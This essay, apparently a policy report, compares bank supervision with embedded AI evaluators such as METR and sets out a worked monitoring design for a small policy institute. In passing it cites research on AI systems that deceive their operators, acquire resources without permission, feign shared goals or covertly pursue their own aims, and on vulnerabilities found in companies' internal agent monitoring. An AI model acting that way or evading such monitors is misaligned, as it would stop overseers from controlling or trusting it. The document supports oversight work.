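After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to investigate why its supervisors had not been more effective. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described excessive deference to the banks. Staff were afraid to speak up, and the search for consensus weakened their criticisms. One interviewee claimed to have seen supervisors come to share the interests of the banks they oversaw, which is known as capture, within three weeks on the job.

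A later dispute suggests the problem may have persisted. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and she secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and claimed the Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to change that finding. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Beim relied on interviews with staff looking back on a disaster and had no comparison group of examiners who worked from outside. His report therefore shows that resident examiners can become deferential, but not that working inside the bank was the cause. Visiting examiners also depend on the bank for information and may hope to work there one day, so they could become deferential too.

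Monitors inside a company can also miss problems because they are looking in the wrong place. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that roughly 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank, but none in that office. METR's first assessment at OpenAI has a similar weakness because it covers only one training run. OpenAI sensibly chose its largest, but a surprising capability could appear in a smaller one.

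Even so, there is good evidence that supervision restrains banks. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines a regional supervisor of savings institutions that moved its office from Arkansas to Texas in 1983 and lost most of its examiners. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere. These examiners visited the institutions and were not stationed there, so the study supports inspection in general more than stationing people inside.

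### Can the evaluators stay independent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. A bank examiner, by contrast, has legal authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to step aside.

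METR has been unusually open about how such dependence affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to what METR could disclose about it. METR says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good relations with the companies. New York's examiners also needed good relations with the banks, even though, unlike METR, they could compel a bank to answer.

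However, METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this (METR (2026)). Anthropic had, for instance, counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. An evaluator who had adopted Anthropic's view would probably not have published this criticism. The November assessment is weaker evidence of independence, because Amodei had already argued in September that AI was increasingly building its successors and that the industry should slow down. A finding that threatened a profitable release would be a stronger test of METR's independence, but there does not yet seem to have been one.

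Auditors' reports can depend heavily on who chooses and pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is unclear which mattered most.

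METR and Transluce have refused payment, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team, partly to screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Defenders of access can answer that staying outside is worse, since an independent critic who knows nothing about internal models has little to criticise. The events of November support them, because forecasters who had not changed their views in response to the companies' own figures did so within days of METR's assessment, despite the redactions. METR's staff also worked on the companies' internal monitoring of their AI agents in three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities at both that outsiders could not have discovered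 by reading system cards.

So access seems worth having even when it somewhat compromises the evaluator. But a company, a minister or another safety organisation may mistake the presence of evaluators for evidence that somebody is in control, when the company can end the arrangement.

### What reaches organisations without access

A policy institute cannot get around these limits through a personal contact at METR. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the METR researchers directly involved know what a non-public model can do, when it will be evaluated or who developed it, and they refer to it by a codename. The rules make sense, since an evaluator that leaked would lose its access, and attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models earlier in 2026. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

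Other organisations therefore depend on published reports. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, as scientists do, and not only a verdict. Companies could then copy one another's safety practices, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge which evaluators were competent. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. Six weeks later, METR's assessment of Anthropic fell far short of that standard because of the redactions.

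Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a commercial motive, but many safety researchers would share the concern, because details of how a company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same. Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards, which do less harm if competitors copy them. Capability monitors most need evidence about capability research, which is harder to publish safely.

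One compromise is to share such evidence privately. Cotra reports that people have tried this between companies and found it very difficult. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum did agree in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but nonprofits are not party to that agreement. An evaluator could also publish the size and date of a change without the method behind it, as METR roughly did in November. Knowing the pace of change may be enough for a policy institute revising its plans, but a researcher designing a safeguard for the new method would still have too little information.

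### People who move between companies and nonprofits

People who leave AI companies for safety organisations bring some of the knowledge missing from the reports. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI, as did Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Former employees usually cannot disclose secrets, but they know how a company makes decisions and which of its public statements to take seriously. Their knowledge of the models goes out of date much faster. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and two years later his forecasts missed the speed-up that METR reported.

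An evaluator can lose its independence when its staff move to the companies they assess. Someone who hopes for a job at a company may assess it leniently, which is presumably why OpenAI's rules for assessors include cooling-off periods. Staff who move can also give their new employer access to confidential information. In 2015 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay $50 million to New York's financial regulator after an employee who had come from the New York Fed obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague there.

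Current employees know the most, but they take a risk by talking. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and of a "significant breach of trust". They replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

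The formal rules also discourage unplanned conversations. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. California's whistleblower protections cover safety staff who report certain serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but not staff who report them to a nonprofit.

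## How should an organisation set up its monitoring and test it?

Suppose the policy institute whose hospital plan assumes eight months of notice has ten staff and can spare one full-time post for monitoring. Its four programmes advise hospitals, build tests of AI agents' hacking skills, study the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and work on legislation. The people named below are invented. No organisation seems to have tried the whole monitoring design described here, though the evidence supports several parts of it.

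### Four questions, each tied to a decision

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's guidance for British officials, tells them to agree on a question before scanning and to plan how they will use the findings. It suggests looking 10 or 20 years ahead, which is too far for this group. So the monitor, Tom Ellis, starts by asking each programme lead what they must decide in the next 12 months, and which assumption, if wrong, would change that decision. He asks in private because Europ Telco's managers disliked exposing their weaknesses to other units.

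| Watch question | Indicator | Main source | Owner | Pre-agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long after a closed model gains a hacking skill can anyone download a model with the same skill? | The lower end of the official estimate falls below the plan's figure | AI Security Institute and the US testing centre | Priya Nair, hospitals | Shorten the plan's timetable within two weeks |
| Do our hacking tests leave room for the next model? | A public model scores 60% on a test built from recent software flaws | Independent testers | Daniel Osei, testing | Give one engineer a month to build a harder test |
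| Is AI speeding up AI research enough to outrun our work on legislation? | Outside assessors find a company's models improving at least 2.5 times as fast as before | METR and other assessors | Helen Marsh, legislation | Send ministers a briefing, already drafted, within a week |
| Can models reason well without writing anything down? | A model loses less than a tenth of its score on hard tasks when it writes no reasoning | Papers and system cards | Lukas Brandt, research | Start no new experiments until a review within two weeks |

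For comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on a test of recent software flaws, and METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9. The indicator for the hospital plan has already appeared.

All four indicators measure what AI can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing security policies on such measures, but economic adjustment policies on observed economic effects. If the group also advised on unemployment, it would need to watch the labour market. The same work advises security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, so Priya's indicator uses the lower end of the estimate.

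Helen's question is the hardest for outsiders to answer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, and most of them need data that only companies hold. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders begin with the number of researchers each company employs and how it divides its computing power. But a company might cut researchers because it is short of money rather than because AI has replaced them, and they warn against relying on any one measure. So Tom records headcounts as supporting evidence and does not let them trigger anything.

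The group could also borrow a published list of warning signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) names seven kinds of behaviour that might show people losing control of an AI system, such as deceiving its operators or acquiring resources without permission. The paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, takes from Cold War warning practice a useful distinction between an indicator, which is something to watch for, and an indication, which is evidence that it is happening. It also defines warning levels from 0, where nobody has seen any of the behaviours, to 5, where control has failed and harm is widespread.

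*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. Level 2 covers isolated incidents and Level 3 covers several with a consistent pattern, so another careful reader might have chosen Level 3. The scheme doesn't include responses for each level, and it mostly describes how AI systems behave, whereas Tom's colleagues need to know what the systems can do. He can use its format, but he has to add the owners and responses.

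### Making the responses work

AI companies have the most practice at deciding responses in advance, through their if-then commitments. In the form Karnofsky (2024) describes, the company also promises to delay deployment if necessary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies, of which nine set capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development.

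The group cannot halt anybody's model, so each response has to be something its owner can do without further permission. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that such commitments settle who will act, and how, without anyone having to predict when. Daniel can release an engineer for a month because the director agreed to it when they wrote the question. If he had to ask again when the score came out, the group would have planned only to discuss a response.

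Test results are often ambiguous. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out later finding that a model had crossed a threshold. A rule that doesn't cover such cases will start an argument when the group has the least time for one. So the group treats "cannot rule out" as a yes whenever the response takes a month of one person's time or less, because that little preparation makes sense even when the danger is unlikely.

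Some findings are worth discussing before anyone acts on them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a wide gap between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would pause the work. Similarly, if a company reports a large speed-up in its own research, Helen can spend an hour working out what she would do if the claim were right, and send the briefing only when outside assessors confirm the figure.

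Groups can also move a threshold once a model gets near it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, describes conditions people might have set in 2020 for pausing AI development, such as a model pretending to share its developers' goals. It argues that AI has now met or nearly met them, so companies should pause. Its author chose the conditions after seeing what happened, which weakens the argument. A list actually written in 2020 would be much better evidence. The group should date each threshold, keep the old versions, and let only the director raise one, with a written reason. Raising one is sometimes justified, for example when a test has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models.

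### Tom's week

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Checking papers that a language model has shortlisted, and reading the best | 10 |
| Following model releases, test results and company reports | 6 |
| Talking to colleagues about their plans | 6 |
| Talking to evaluators, researchers and former company staff | 5 |
| Writing entries and memos, and chasing old ones | 5 |
| Reading flagged items that fit none of the four questions | 3 |
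| Running tests and keeping the log | 3 |
| Spare, for urgent findings | 2 |
| Total | 40 |

The first filter in the triage example passed 517 papers a month. At three minutes each, they take Tom about six hours a week, which leaves him four hours to read the important ones in full. A colleague joins him for two hours a week to judge the last few dozen, and each of the four owners gives him half an hour a week. The design therefore takes about 14 hours a week.

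*The Futures Toolkit* allows for a single dedicated scanner but says they should consult widely because one person may take a narrow view. In its main method, each member of a group of scanners writes one short article a week. If each article took two hours, a staff of ten would spend 20 hours a week on them, equal to half of Tom's post, and many articles would have nothing to do with the four questions. Colleagues can instead send Tom links without having to write anything.

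### One complete entry

The government's horizon-scanning template has fields for the topic, the date, who submitted it, the likely impact, the certainty and the time horizon. It uses separate scores from 1 to 5 for impact and certainty, which distinguishes an unlikely disaster from a probable nuisance. Tom adds fields for the plan affected by the finding, what could make the finding wrong, and what became of it.

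| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How long after a closed model gains a hacking skill can anyone download a model with the same skill? |
| Finding | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. |
| Source | AI Security Institute, original report |
| Entered | 4 December 2026, Tom Ellis |
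| Plan affected | Hospital plan, which assumes eight months |
| Impact | 4 |
| Certainty | 4 that the gap is under eight months; 2 that attackers will use the models that quickly |
| Time horizon | Now |
| What could make it wrong | The comparison rests on two models. Their developers may have trained them for the tests. Attackers face obstacles that the tests leave out. |
| Response | Shorten the timetable to four months |
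| Owner and deadline | Priya Nair, 18 December |
| Outcome | Open |

Priya doesn't need to see most of this. Tom sends her a memo.

> To: Priya Nair
> From: Tom Ellis, 4 December
> Subject: Your hospital plan should assume four months of notice, not eight
>
> Anyone can now download models that hack about as well as the closed models of four to seven months ago. The plan gives hospitals eight months to prepare after a closed model shows a new skill, so some of them would finish too late. We agreed that you would shorten the timetable within two weeks if this happened, which means by 18 December. If you would rather keep it, please write down why, and what would change your mind. I think there's about an 80% chance that the next comparison also shows a gap of less than eight months, though the tests may overstate what attackers can do in practice. Could we spend 20 minutes on Monday working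 out which steps could start earlier?

The subject line contains the whole message, in case Priya reads no further. The outcome field matters as much as the memo, because an entry still open after 18 December shows that the fourth step of monitoring, changing the plan or deciding to keep it, has failed.

### Which choices rest on evidence

| Choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Writing to a named person about that person's plan | Monteiro's study of 137 scouting reports, from one company |
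| Spending as much time talking to colleagues as to outsiders | The same study, and the habits of its scouts |
| Using a language model for the first pass | Good results in medical screening, where the criteria are explicit |
| Having two people judge the final papers | The TASTE researchers agreed more after discussion; in medical reviews one screener misses 13% of relevant studies on average, and two miss 3% |
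| Hiring someone with technical training | Forecasting records and the Soviet mathematics study, both indirect |
| Making owners answer in writing | Judgement, prompted by Polaroid |
| The number of questions, the thresholds and the deadlines | Judgement |
| The hours for each task | Mostly judgement |
| One full post instead of two half posts | Judgement |

An organisation could reasonably make the last choice differently. Two half-time posts would protect the group if one person resigned, and would give it two sets of contacts. But each person would have about 20 hours a week to follow a fast-moving subject, and both would need to keep up with the same news.

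### Estimating what everybody missed

Tom cannot tell from his own list what is missing from it. So twice a year he and a colleague each take two days to search, separately, for everything published in one month that bears on one watch question. Suppose Tom finds 30 relevant items, the colleague finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. Tom found 12 of the colleague's 20, which suggests that he finds about 60% of what exists. If his 30 items are 60% of the total, the total is 50. In general,

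N = (M × n) / m,

where M and n are the numbers each person found, m is the number they both found, and N is the estimated total. Between them they found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 items, so about 12 escaped them both.

Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, applied it to medical research. They looked for clinical trials in almost eleven years of one diabetes journal, first with the Medline database and then by hand. Using the method, they estimated that there were 160 trials (95% confidence interval 158 to 164), about two of which neither search had found.

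Other medical reviewers have since used capture–recapture. One team with 40 articles on trauma care estimated that it had missed three. Researchers working on a gastroenterology review compared several statistical models, and the best of the models they selected by hand gave an estimate of 82 missing articles (52 to 128). *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* tested whether reviewers could decide when to stop searching based on the estimate, using four databases and the osteoporosis literature.

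Tom's numbers are small, so his estimate is rough. Spoor and colleagues recommend a corrected formula for small samples:

N = (M + 1)(n + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

This gives an estimate of 49 items, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37 to 61. He and his colleague already have 38, so they may have missed anywhere from none to about 23.

Both formulas assume that the searches are independent, meaning that the colleague is no more likely to find an item Tom found than one he missed. The two searches in Spoor and colleagues' study were fairly close to independent because they missed articles for different reasons. The hand searcher overlooked some, while the Medline search missed those with poor indexing or uninformative abstracts.

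Two people in the same office are much less independent. Suppose they both rely on the same newsletters, which mention 50 relevant items, while another 30 items appear in none of them. The formula still gives a total of about 50, because it only covers items that both people had some chance of finding. The true total is 80, so they have missed 42 items rather than the 12 that the formula implies.

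Using different sources helps, but well-known items are easier for everybody to find, which makes the estimated total too low. Suppose there are 50 relevant items, 25 prominent and 25 obscure, and two searchers each independently find 80% of the prominent ones and 20% of the obscure ones. Each finds 25 items, of which they share 17 on average, so the formula gives a total of 37. Together they have found 33, so they would think they had missed four when they had missed 17.

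Tom should therefore treat the estimate as the likely minimum number of items he has missed. He can improve it by having the colleague start from places he doesn't use, such as conference programmes or foreign-language sources. But if they divide the subject between them, they will have few items in common and the estimate will be too high. They should judge relevance together after pooling their lists. Otherwise an item that Tom saw and rejected will count as one he never found, even though he would need better judgement, not more searching, to catch it.

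The items a search misses may also differ from the ones it finds. Ewald and colleagues (2022) studied medical references that were in the databases searched. Of the references the searches missed, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of those they found. For Tom, the equivalent might be a company blog post or a code release that nobody wrote up as a paper. A pair of searchers cannot count work that a company keeps secret.

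### Replaying a past period

A replay tests whether the watch questions would have worked at an earlier date. Someone gathers what was public up to that date, applies the indicators, and checks which responses they would have triggered.

The results are mixed for the four advances of 2024 to 2026. Priya's question compares open-weight models with closed ones, so it would probably have caught DeepSeek, and she would not have needed unusual contacts. Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for signs of large catastrophes, listed DeepSeek's new model among its top items in the last week of 2024, about four weeks before the stock market reacted. Nuño Sempere posted that edition on the Effective Altruism Forum. None of the four questions would have caught the mathematics results, and Daniel's would have missed HAWK because his indicator covers flaws in software. Helen's main indicator would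 not have been triggered even in November, but the companies' figures in September would have prompted her to spend an hour on the subject.

Even this result overstates how well the monitoring works, because Tom wrote the questions after the events. A fairer test would use a period he didn't have in mind when he wrote them, and would include false alarms such as Reflection 70B and quiet months when the right response was to do nothing. If a language model does the screening, the group should use one whose training data end before the replayed period begins, because otherwise its answers may draw on training data about the events. The two misses are also the best reason for the three hours a week that Tom spends on items that fit no question.

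### Planting known items

Airport security software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag to check that the screener is paying attention. Tom's colleagues can run a similar test with papers. Each month, one of them adds two or three papers that the group has already judged important, but that Tom hasn't seen, to the material the language model screens. Later they check whether the model or Tom dropped each paper, or whether it reached an owner.

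This measures recall directly and shows which stage failed. However, it takes many months to get a good estimate of Tom's recall. If he finds seven of ten planted papers, his true rate could be between about 40% and 90%. The language model is easier to test, because a colleague can feed it a hundred known papers in an afternoon.

Planted papers resemble what the group already thinks is important, so the test doesn't show much about how well the group would spot surprises. Colleagues should plant only genuine papers and tell Tom about each one within a few days, or he might repeat it to somebody outside.

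### The log

For every finding that mattered, Tom records when it became public, when he entered it, when the owner read the memo, when the plan changed, and the date by which the plan had to change. If a test result comes out on the 1st, Tom enters it on the 5th, and Priya reads the memo on the 6th but doesn't revise the plan until the 20th, hiring a faster reader would save at most four of the 19 days.

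He also logs near misses, such as a finding that reached the group only by luck, or one that nobody acted on but that turned out to be harmless. Sentinel has described a near miss in which it had warning of Iranian strikes on Israel a week ahead and again the day before. Part of its emergency team met during and after the strikes and took no action, but the team learned how to meet faster next time. An organisation that recorded only its successes and disasters would lose that lesson.

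The director should decide in advance when to end the monitoring post. If, after a year, no plan owner has changed a plan or written down a good reason for keeping one, the organisation should spend the salary on something else. A year could pass without any warnings that mattered, but that is unlikely at the current pace of AI.

### Should organisations share the work?

Much of Tom's reading duplicates what other groups do. If five organisations each spend six hours a week checking the same shortlist of abstracts, one shared check would save them 24 hours a week. Some shared services already exist. Sentinel says it processes millions of news items a week, using language models for the first pass and forecasters to add probabilities. *The Futures Toolkit* describes a platform on which civil society organisations scan together and circulate a newsletter. For incidents, *Scheming in the wild*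 (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) proposes using publicly available evidence to detect real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals.

The drawback of sharing one filter is that every organisation misses the same papers. If five organisations each missed 10% of the important papers independently, all five would miss only one in 100,000. With a shared filter that missed 10%, they would all miss one in ten. Real organisations read similar sources, so the difference is smaller in practice, but it is probably still large.

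Organisations that rely on the same source can all miss the same incidents. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that an observatory run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has recorded more than 1,600 incidents this year in which people lost control of an AI system to some degree. The observatory relies on users' posts on the social network X, and most of this year's cases came from software developers. A hospital whose AI system ignored its instructions would be unlikely to post about it, so every group that depended on the observatory might conclude that hospitals had no such trouble.

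Sharing sources can also make a rumour look better supported than it is, if a minister hears it from three groups that all read the same newsletter. And it increases the overlap between what two searchers find, which lowers the estimate of missed items even though the real number may be growing.

The best compromise is probably to share the first pass and the records of what each group rejected, while each group decides for itself what to change in response to a finding. Each group could also cover one source that no other group reads and add it to the pool. Groups could tell one another their thresholds too. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that AI companies have clear internal triggers but no adequate way to coordinate their responses when one is reached. Safety organisations could easily end up in the same position, with five groups setting private thresholds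 and briefing the same minister in different months.

Pooling also takes time. *The Futures Toolkit* notes that a scan of other people's scans will be out of date. A weekly digest adds a few days, which hardly matters for Helen's work on legislation. Daniel may have only eight weeks between models, so he should get test results straight from the testers.
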